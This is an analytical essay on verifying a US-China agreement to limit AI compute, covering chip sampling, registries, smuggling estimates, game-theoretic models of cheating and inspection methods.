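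With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a cheater would need about 3,200 compromised chips running nonstop to reach the limit within a year. Testing 1 device in 1,000 would catch at least one of them with 96% probability. If devices are distributed randomly and the cheater's bloc receives only half of them, the cheater has to compromise about 6,400 to end up with 3,200, which raises the probability of detection to 99.8%.

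The protection weakens as the limit falls or chips get faster, because a cheater then needs fewer chips. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 320 chips would be enough to reach it, and the same sampling would detect them only 27% of the time. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If chips were that fast, the cheater could reach the original limit with about 1,400 of them, and the chance of detection would be 75%.

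Testing 1 in 100 devices would restore a 95% chance of detection for the batch of 320. If the harsh tests ruin every sampled device and each device costs $30,000, this would cost $300 million per million devices made, compared with $30 million at the original rate.

These figures also hold only if the tests always recognize a compromised device. Aarne and Petrie suggest doing the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If laboratories imaged one sampled device in ten, only 1 in 10,000 devices would be checked for flaws that only imaging could reveal. The chance of catching a batch of 1,000 devices with such a flaw would fall from 63% to under 10%.

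Testing a sample of devices at any affordable rate is nearly useless against the leak of a single model. A cheater needs only one compromised device that can receive the weights, and even testing 1 in 100 would miss it 99% of the time. An inspector or a spy might still find a forbidden training run during the months it takes, but nobody can recall a model once it has been copied. Protection therefore has to come from the factory controls, the enclosure and the tests on every guarantee processor. The owner of a valuable model could also send it only to devices whose history its own bloc had checked, which would reduce the number of places where a compromised device could do harm.

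### The registry

The 2024 memo proposed doing without a chip registry. That would work only if flexHEGs were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if chips without them were not a concern. Aarne and Petrie consider it very unlikely that these conditions will hold when states first come to rely on flexHEGs. A registry would guide inspections and let governments identify whom to hold responsible for a violation.

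The blocs first have to agree on which chips the agreement covers. The US export rules show that a workable definition is possible. Aarne and Petrie write that after the government revised its definition in October 2023, smuggling replaced the earlier practice of selling chips that fell just outside the rules. A better definition makes the registry more important, because cheaters who can't use a loophole have to hide chips instead.

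The registry would also cover chip factories and chipmaking machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests identifying the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and requiring the companies at those bottlenecks to register their production facilities. The inspections in the table come from Aarne and Petrie, and the warning signs are suggestions.

| Registered item | What inspectors check | Sign that the safeguard is failing |
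|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG devices | The registered owner still has the device, and nobody has tampered with it | Devices are often unavailable on the day of a visit |
| Other powerful AI chips | The owner still has them and has not joined them into an undeclared cluster | Owners buy more chips than they have the space or power to run |
| Data centers | The site has no unregistered clusters | The site uses far more electricity than its registered chips need |
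| Chip factories | The production lines make no unregistered AI chips | The plant uses more material than its registered output explains |
| Chipmaking equipment | Each machine is on its registered production line | Someone orders parts or repairs for a machine the registry does not list |

The odds of detection in a random inspection are calculated the same way as in factory sampling. Suppose a site holds 300,000 devices, about the H100 equivalent of the largest AI data center in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the operator has secretly removed 3,000 of them, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same inspection has only a 0.1% chance of finding a single device that was tampered with and left in place.

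Cameras could cover the time between visits. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its nuclear inspections. In a data center, the cameras would show whether anyone was adding, removing or altering chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the operator's. Aarne and Petrie add that the footage must not reveal anything about the computations.

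Each registry entry needs to name the chip's user as well as its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies owned very little of it and rented the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If the registry listed only owners, an investigator would find the cloud company's name when its customer had broken the rule.

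Estimates of China's computing power show how much these definitions matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later estimate, based largely on customs records, that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, and puts the share at about an eighth. The estimates also differ in date and method, but an agreement that capped "Chinese compute" without specifying what it counted would invite a dispute.

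### Chips that already exist

A factory check doesn't cover chips made before the agreement. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined power of roughly 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that continued, the total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Every year without flexHEGs on new chips therefore greatly increases the number that the blocs will have to track in some other way.

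Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of chips from chipmakers' records and any existing government registries, then recalling some of the chips to add flexHEG capabilities. For the rest, inspectors would have to rely on limits and monitoring that do not need special hardware. They also propose a low threshold for registration, because registering a chip is cheap and would make it much easier to impose stricter oversight later if smaller chips proved dangerous.

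Concentrated ownership makes a chip census easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A census of these five companies could cover most of the stock, but it would miss the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s held by others.

Public data are too rough to serve as the census. Epoch AI estimates the number of dedicated AI chips from five designers, mostly using revenue and analysts' reports, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated its total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Governments with access to sales records could count chips much more accurately. But a government could press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify those records, and Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be quite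 difficult to prove that no secret government data center exists.

### How many chips go astray

The best evidence on hidden chips comes from smuggling to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 in two ways. The first lists diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for possibly false allegations and undiscovered cases, giving a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by the amount each probably sold, then allows for chips that bypassed those sellers, giving about 700,000.

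Combining the two, they estimated 660,000 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock. If all of these chips were in one place and each performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days. They are scattered among many buyers, who probably could not combine them, but a census that accounted for 97% of the world's chips could still miss enough to break almost any limit.

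The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers guessed that outsiders had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. They based this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026) used public records to identify diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

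Nvidia disputes that the problem is significant. After a security company found 32 banned Nvidia chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed diversion of less than 0.5% (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). But court cases cover only what investigators have found and prosecuted. Nvidia's chief executive also told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (The Straits Times, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*).

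Smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating on an agreement. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had no duty to stop it. Under an agreement, both governments would have promised to help. But a government that decided to cheat could devote far more resources to hiding chips than a smuggler can.

### Chips reported missing

To make it harder for a state to hide chips by claiming to have lost them, Aarne and Petrie would require owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices could also log when they were on and off, and the owner would have to explain any long gaps. After the fire in the earlier example, inspectors would expect to find the wreckage of about 40,000 chips.

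If a device stays missing, the blocs could remove its public key from the list of genuine devices. Nobody would then accept its receipts or send it a protected model, but it could still run computations unless it needed a license.

Negotiators would also have to decide how many unexplained losses to tolerate. The allowance should be a number of chips rather than a percentage, because the 3,200 devices that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year are 0.32% of a fleet of one million but only 0.06% of a fleet of five million. Losses also add up from year to year, so the allowance should apply to the running total.

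Megaspeed, the customer suspected of smuggling, shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap in chip counts. Epoch AI's smuggling report cites press findings that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the difference may have been chips awaiting installation, which can take weeks or months after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The Epoch AI researchers acknowledged that none of the missing chips might have reached China. A registry would need an installation deadline, after which a chip that had not appeared would count as missing.

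Warnings only help if someone acts on them. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked buyers by the summer of 2025. According to a New York Times investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the following eight months. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team.

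Inspections can also fail because of who does them. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell more, often carry them out. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, and in another case they allege that employees of Super Micro, a server maker, helped deceive inspectors about which machines they were seeing. FlexHEG devices would help because an inspector could request a signed reply from each one instead of trusting its label. The inspector would still need to work for someone who doesn't benefit from a clean report.

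Comparing records from different sources also helps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling, though it is not proof. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that a Thai buyer lacked the data-center capacity for the servers it had ordered. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth are not a red flag. A joint registry could settle such disputes by asking buyers to show where the chips will go before the seller ships them.

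### Consumer GPUs

Gaming graphics chips would be hard to include in any registry because millions of people own them, yet Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-center chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt gaming chips. Large companies already avoid building AI data centers from them, for legal and practical reasons. A single buyer trying to collect enough of them to matter would stand out, and inspectors could ask distributors to document a random sample of their sales.

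Aarne and Petrie accept the risk that criminals and terrorists could use a few of these chips, because such groups would be unlikely to obtain the weights of a powerful model if flexHEGs protected them. A requirement on new consumer chips would also do little about the ones people already own.

I find this convincing under current conditions but less so under a strict agreement, because exempt chips become more valuable as states get less computing power from registered ones. Tom's Hardware reports that the crackdown on smuggling has already led some people to adapt gaming chips for AI work where they can. Warning signs would include bulk orders of powerful gaming chips and sudden price rises that demand from gamers does not explain.

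### What intelligence agencies add

Inspectors can count the chips at sites a state has declared, but they usually need others to find undeclared ones. In nuclear arms control, intelligence agencies have helped by identifying undeclared facilities for the IAEA to investigate. Aarne and Petrie cite Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Israel bombed the site before the IAEA could inspect it, which shows a drawback of relying on intelligence agencies. An agency serves its own government, which may prefer to act alone or say nothing about a violation.

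For AI, agencies would look for unexplained new buildings in satellite images, industrial sites that a state could convert into data centers, and possible front companies. They might also notice sudden changes in leading researchers' behavior that suggest a secret project. Unlike the registry, this work starts with who might want to cheat, so it could uncover a plan before any chips go missing.

Intelligence can also reveal smuggling after it has happened. The Epoch AI researchers point out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Late detection would help to punish a state that had broken an agreement, though perhaps only after it had finished training the forbidden model.

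The same agencies would be trying to defeat the device. Aarne and Petrie would invite them to attack the production process and report what they found, but an agency that found a flaw might value keeping it secret more than any reward. A state could also accuse its rival falsely and withhold its evidence, claiming it had to protect a source. It would be safer for a tip to trigger an inspection than an immediate penalty, because inspectors could then check the claim.

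Failure is hardest to detect here, because an agency finds nothing both when it misses something and when there is nothing to find. Each bloc could test the other by hiding a small batch of chips, with the joint body's knowledge, and seeing how long the other took to report it. The test would be imperfect, because an agency that found the chips might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it found them.

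## Testing whether states would join the agreement and keep to it

Even if two blocs could count every chip, each would still have to decide whether it would be better off inside the agreement or outside it. Aarne and Petrie model this choice as a simple game in an appendix to their report on international security, and conclude that an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions. The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win an AI race and how dangerous they think the race would be. One of the conditions printed in the appendix is wrong.

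### When cheating pays

The game has two players who have agreed to limit AI development. Either can secretly break the agreement. Once the other player finds out, it drops its own limits, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

Let an agreement that both sides keep be worth 1 to each of them. U(W) is the value of winning the race, so U(W) = 2 means that a state values winning twice as much as the agreement. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a war between great powers or a loss of control over AI. P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating therefore does not pay if

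U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 10% as an example. The first two terms multiply to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/1.35, or 0.74. If the other side detects cheating at once, that chance should be close to 0.5. It rises the longer the cheater can work in secret, so the agreement can tolerate some delay in detection.

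With U(W) = 2 and the same risk, the limit falls to 0.56, and the agreement needs almost instant detection. U(W) would be 2 for a state that valued resources in proportion to their amount and expected to hold half of them under the agreement, or 10 if it expected to hold a tenth. Aarne and Petrie prefer 1.5 as a compromise between this proportional valuation and the view that states care little for gains beyond what they already have.

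They base P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the average future and could also cause smaller catastrophes. But the game depends on what governments believe, and a government might put the risk at only 1%.

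Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable, whatever the cheater's chance of winning, if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). This is a mistake. A cheater who is certain to win the race still expects only U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than 1 when

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

The two conditions agree only at U(W) = 2. At 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the printed one is 67%, so the error only makes the agreement look weaker than it is. At 4, the correct threshold is 75% and the printed one is 25%. A negotiator who relied on the printed rule might then think an agreement was safe at a 30% risk, although a cheater with a 90% chance of winning would expect 2.5 times what cooperation offers. The report's main text also has a smaller error. It says the result holds when states value winning *at least* 1.5 times as much as the balance of power, but the appendix assumes *at most* 1.5.

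### If losing is survivable, or trust is incomplete

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than catastrophe. If losing is worth L, cheating does not pay when

P(W | D) < [1/(1 − P(doom)) − L] / [U(W) − L].

With L = 0.5, the limit in their example falls from 0.74 to 0.61. The table shows the effect for other values.

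| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Limit on the cheater's chance of winning, if losing is worth 0 | Same limit, if losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

If the limit is below 0.5, a state would prefer an even race to the agreement, so better detection cannot help. This happens at U(W) = 2 and a 10% risk once losing is worth half as much as cooperating. Verification matters most in the middle of the table, because states would keep the agreement even with poor verification when the risk is very high, and would break it despite perfect verification when the prize is very large.

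The 0.74 limit also assumes that a state is certain its rival is complying. If both cheated at the same time and had even odds of winning, each would have an expected payoff of 0.675 in Aarne and Petrie's example. A state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, so racing is also an equilibrium. If cheating first gives a 65% chance of winning, a state should comply only if it is at least 62% sure that its rival is complying. If faster detection cuts that chance to 55%, the state needs to be only 21% sure. This may be the model's best argument for flexHEGs, because rivals with little trust in each other could still cooperate if their devices exposed cheating quickly.

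### Getting the leader to join

A state deciding whether to sign faces much the same choice as one deciding whether to cheat, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values, but their example values are not quite enough for this. With winning worth U(W) = 1.5 and a 10% risk, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. The leader would join only if it put the risk above 17%, or above 23% if losing were worth 0.5.

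The follower could also offer a concession. In the example, anything that raises the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8% would be enough. A race is worth only 0.27 to the follower, so if the two sides can transfer value at no loss, it could give up as much as 0.73 before it would rather race. With U(W) = 2, the concession would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by at least 44%, which the follower could still provide.

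The form of the concession also matters. If the follower lets the leader keep more chips or gives it a higher training limit, the leader may get further ahead. If its chance of winning rose from 80% to 90%, racing would be worth 1.215, and the original concession would no longer be enough to keep the leader in the agreement. Concessions in trade or territory would be safer because they make the agreement more valuable without improving the leader's chance of winning a race.

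This is a version of the commitment problem that the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still fail to reach one, because the state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later. The weakening state may then prefer to fight early. Enforced rules would make the leader's promise more credible than proof of past compliance would, and so would a sovereignty guarantee if anyone could verify it.

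### The argument that breakout is too easy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks such agreements would fail. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. If the race were tight, he thinks any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable, at least in the early phase, because each side would be tempted to break out and would fear the other was about to.

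Aarne and Petrie's game is consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument. A decisive advantage implies a high U(W), and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, implies that a short head start could be enough to win. With U(W) = 4 and a 10% risk, the table gives a limit of 0.28, and no agreement between equals would hold. The disagreement is about the inputs. Aschenbrenner's case is weaker if governments believe that a hurried intelligence explosion is likely to go wrong, because the explosion would then make the race more dangerous as well as making victory more valuable.

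In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the longer a pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond if the follower cheats. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the paused leader, which is longer than its six-month lag because it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap in ability is unchanged.

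Let C be the value of mutual restraint, R the value of a race, and T the value of an unanswered breakout. Monitoring finds a secret program at an average rate of m times per month, and w is the number of months in which a finding would still be useful. The cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), so compliance is at least as good as cheating if

R + e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C, which means m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

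Each side also pays η per unit of monitoring, m, and will not pay more than it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most (C − R)/η. As w shrinks, the monitoring needed for deterrence rises until it costs more than the agreement is worth.

Gan's example sets C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1 and η = 27, which gives a critical window of 6.9 months and lets the agreement hold until month 18.9 of a pause. The agreement could hold until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. If restarting development after a discovery took two months, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. A five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario for the United States and China, would need considerably better terms.

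Gan's results also give some support to Aschenbrenner's worry about a tight race. If two countries have equal AI and a six-month lead would be decisive, Gan finds that no agreement can hold at the baseline monitoring cost. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

These dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost without estimating them. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In Gan's simulation, however, the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of ability before a follower that overtook it during the pause. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's breakout would fail.

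The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. It suggests that flexHEGs could help by making monitoring cheaper and faster, and by supporting a cap on the number of chips. Growth in computing power shortens the window, so a cap that stopped this growth would address the cause. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. The model counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets that monitoring exposes, so it probably understates the benefit of a device built to protect those secrets.

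In Gan's model, a betrayed state may prefer to let the cheater win if a race is very dangerous and losing is survivable. Aarne and Petrie assume that it will always join the race, which is rational if losing is worth nothing. When Gan uses an 80% chance of catastrophe for a race from the start of the pause, the leader would initially rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. A higher risk of catastrophe thus makes cheating less attractive but can also make the threat of punishment less credible.

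States could threaten sabotage instead of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks on the project. Sabotage could reduce a cheater's chance of winning without requiring the victim to build dangerous AI itself. But it could also start a war, and a state that has lost track of 40,000 chips may not know which building to attack. Receipts and chip registries could make this deterrence more precise, though a state might fear that registering its data centers would give its rival a list of targets.

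### Proof or enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, even though it is easier to leave, because the victim's fast response keeps P(W | D) close to 0.5.

When rules are enforced, a flaw known to only one state would leave its rival bound by them. Suppose using the flaw gives that state a 90% chance of winning. With U(W) = 1.5 and a 10% risk, its expected payoff is 1.215 and its rival's is 0.135. Fear of this outcome alone might lead a government to refuse to sign.

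The danger depends on the kind of flaw. A state that has to open every casing by hand will unlock its chips slowly and might be caught before it gets far. A firmware flaw could let it unlock a large share of its chips in a short time. Reviewing the software therefore matters at least as much to the stability of a ruleset agreement as strengthening the enclosure.

A state can also look for flaws without deciding to cheat. It could study the device while its chips obeyed every rule, and save any flaw it found for later use. Each side would expect the other to do this. A verification-only agreement creates the same temptation, since a flaw would let a state forge receipts, but a victim that learned of the forgery could respond with all of its chips.

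The main argument for enforced rules is that a verification-only agreement could collapse overnight, and the longer it had lasted, the more unrestricted chips both sides would have for the race. Aarne and Petrie expect this race to be faster and more dangerous than one that started without an agreement. In their model, the greater danger makes cheating less attractive. If the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 30%, the limit on P(W | D) rises from 0.74 to 0.95. But if the agreement fails anyway, through a mistake or a false accusation, an even race is worth 0.525 to each side instead of 0.675.

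Enforced rules would also be better if a brief violation could be decisive. Aarne and Petrie consider this implausible at present, because nearly real-time verification might leave a cheater only hours to finish. The margin may be smaller than this suggests, since a bloc with a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could in principle use up a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 28 hours, and could train a model with ten times that much compute in 12 days. Turning that model into a lasting advantage would presumably take longer, but the rival would need to plan its response in advance.

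On balance, proof of compliance looks more stable between two blocs with similar computing power and good intelligence about each other, because both could use the time that fast detection gives them. A state with few chips gains much less from fast detection because it could not win the race that would follow, so it has more reason to want enforced rules, provided it trusts the device.

### Repairing an agreement after a violation

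In practice, some forms of cheating are more serious than others. In Aarne and Petrie's examples, a state might refuse an inspection or privately research ways to defeat the device, or it might go as far as training a forbidden model at a secret site. Their game treats all of these as a complete breakdown of the agreement, so it cannot show which violations the agreement could survive.

It suggests when repair is possible, because after a violation both sides must decide again whether to join, with new chances of winning. If the cheater's head start has raised its chance of winning to 70%, returning to the agreement is still better for it than racing at U(W) = 1.5 and a 10% risk. At 80%, the cheater would want a concession, as any other leader would. Granting one would reward the violation and encourage another, so the victim might do better to insist that the cheater first give up its gains,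 for example by deleting the forbidden model. A flexHEG could help prove the deletion if the weights had never left approved devices, but a model trained on ordinary chips could have copies anywhere.

The discovery of one secret data center would also make each side wonder whether there are others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a while. Negotiators could write these terms into the agreement at the start, when neither side knows which one will need to rebuild trust. They could also agree on modest penalties for minor violations, so that a state does not have to choose between ignoring a refused inspection and ending the agreement.

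### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have begun to talk about AI but not about limits on it. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 within their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

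Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control.

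The military understanding is the most concrete promise so far, but it is also one of the hardest to verify. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. FlexHEGs would help little, since a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a weapon.

A second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Neither side appears to have published results from that round. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

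Public statements give a rough idea of the values the US government would use in the model. VOA quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good" and opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests a low P(doom). TechRadar reports Bessent's view that China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, which suggests a high chance of winning. If the US government put P(doom) at 5% and its chance of winning at 80%, with U(W) at 1.5, racing would be worth 1.14 to it, and China would have to offer a concession worth at least 14% of the agreement's value. These inputs are guesses, and what leaders say in public may differ from what they believe.

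Access to American chips may also be a weaker incentive for China than it once was. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under license, while China builds its own chips. More advanced chips might still interest Chinese companies, but current US policy rules out offering them.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks could help, because negotiators can exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, which would not improve either side's odds in a race. Since testing is on the agenda, the two governments could also begin work on verification by trying a private evaluation on a harmless model. This would not limit AI development, so neither government would have to decide yet whether it would rather race.

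## Judging whether simpler verification would do

The United States and China could agree on limits long before anyone can mass-produce flexHEGs. Inspectors, satellites and informants need no new chips, and states have used all of them to check other agreements. Power meters and sampled recomputation need more development but also work with existing chips. Before deciding to wait for flexHEGs, a government should work out what these methods can verify.

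*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, breaks the problem into four questions. Did declared work happen as the developer claims? Does the resulting model have the required properties? Do the declared jobs account for everything that known data centers did? Has anyone hidden a data center?

They describe six largely independent ways to answer these questions: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, physical sensors combined with recomputation, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They count flexHEGs as a version of the network devices. They think determined states could probably get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, but that the methods that rely on people need little preparation.

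### Checking known data centers

Inspectors can count a site's chips, match their identifiers to a declared inventory, and look for tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets a member state request an inspection at short notice if it suspects a violation.

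*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. If two rival teams each made 18 visits a year, the New START limit, they would need more than nine years to see every site once, even at the low estimate. Not all of these sites hold AI chips, but an AI agreement would still need cameras between visits or far more inspectors than New START did.

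*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspection established but invasive. It rates video inspection as relatively established and invasive mainly during setup. Location checks based on signal delay are not invasive, but they are new.

Inspectors can see that a chip is present or switched off, but not what it has computed. Power meters and network devices give some evidence of what a chip has computed, but Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone can miss a great deal of hidden computation. Baker and colleagues think small margins of error might require a sensor or network device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Network devices also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Baker and colleagues therefore think these methods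 suit the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing matters less.

Recomputation tests the developer's account of a training run. The developer saves regular snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data, and gives the verifier fingerprints of these files. The verifier later picks segments of the run at random. A small trusted cluster starts from the snapshot before each segment, repeats the training, and checks that the result is close to the next snapshot.

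The verifier supplies and runs the computers in this cluster, so it can trust the result. The developer's side controls the building, monitors everyone who leaves, and blocks all cables and radio signals except an agreed channel, so that the model stays inside.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP consists of 100,000 equal segments, and the verifier repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. That takes 10²³ FLOP, or about 12 days on 100 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the developer faked 3% of the segments, the verifier has a 95% chance of picking at least one faked segment.

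This assumes that the test can recognize fake records. A developer may be able to invent convincing records of training that never happened and use the chips for forbidden work instead. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems. A Chinese verifier checking an American laboratory would also have to rerun the work on American chips it might not trust, or have the code converted to run on its own chips. Simulating the American chips instead would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation, according to one of the 18 experts Baker and colleagues interviewed.

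### Finding data centers nobody declared

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs rows of cooling towers that look out of place beside a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. One automatic classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

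A state could also hide a large site underground, release the heat into a body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. They add that hiding a site tends to require more people. For example, few companies have experience building data centers underwater, and any of their employees could reveal the project.

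Whistleblowers could reveal almost any kind of violation, but nobody knows how reliably they would come forward. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of 20 vetted people, it would be 18%, or 2% if each person's chance of reporting were 0.1%.

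Governments can try to make whistleblowing more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch received $83 million in total. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, since a government could block other ways of reporting. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may shrink engineering teams by automating their work, leaving fewer people who could report violations.

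| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Which chips are present, and whether they are intact and switched on | Usable now | Do the forbidden work at another site |
| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | Usable now | Hide the site or keep it small |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Usable now, with uncertain results | Use a small, loyal team |
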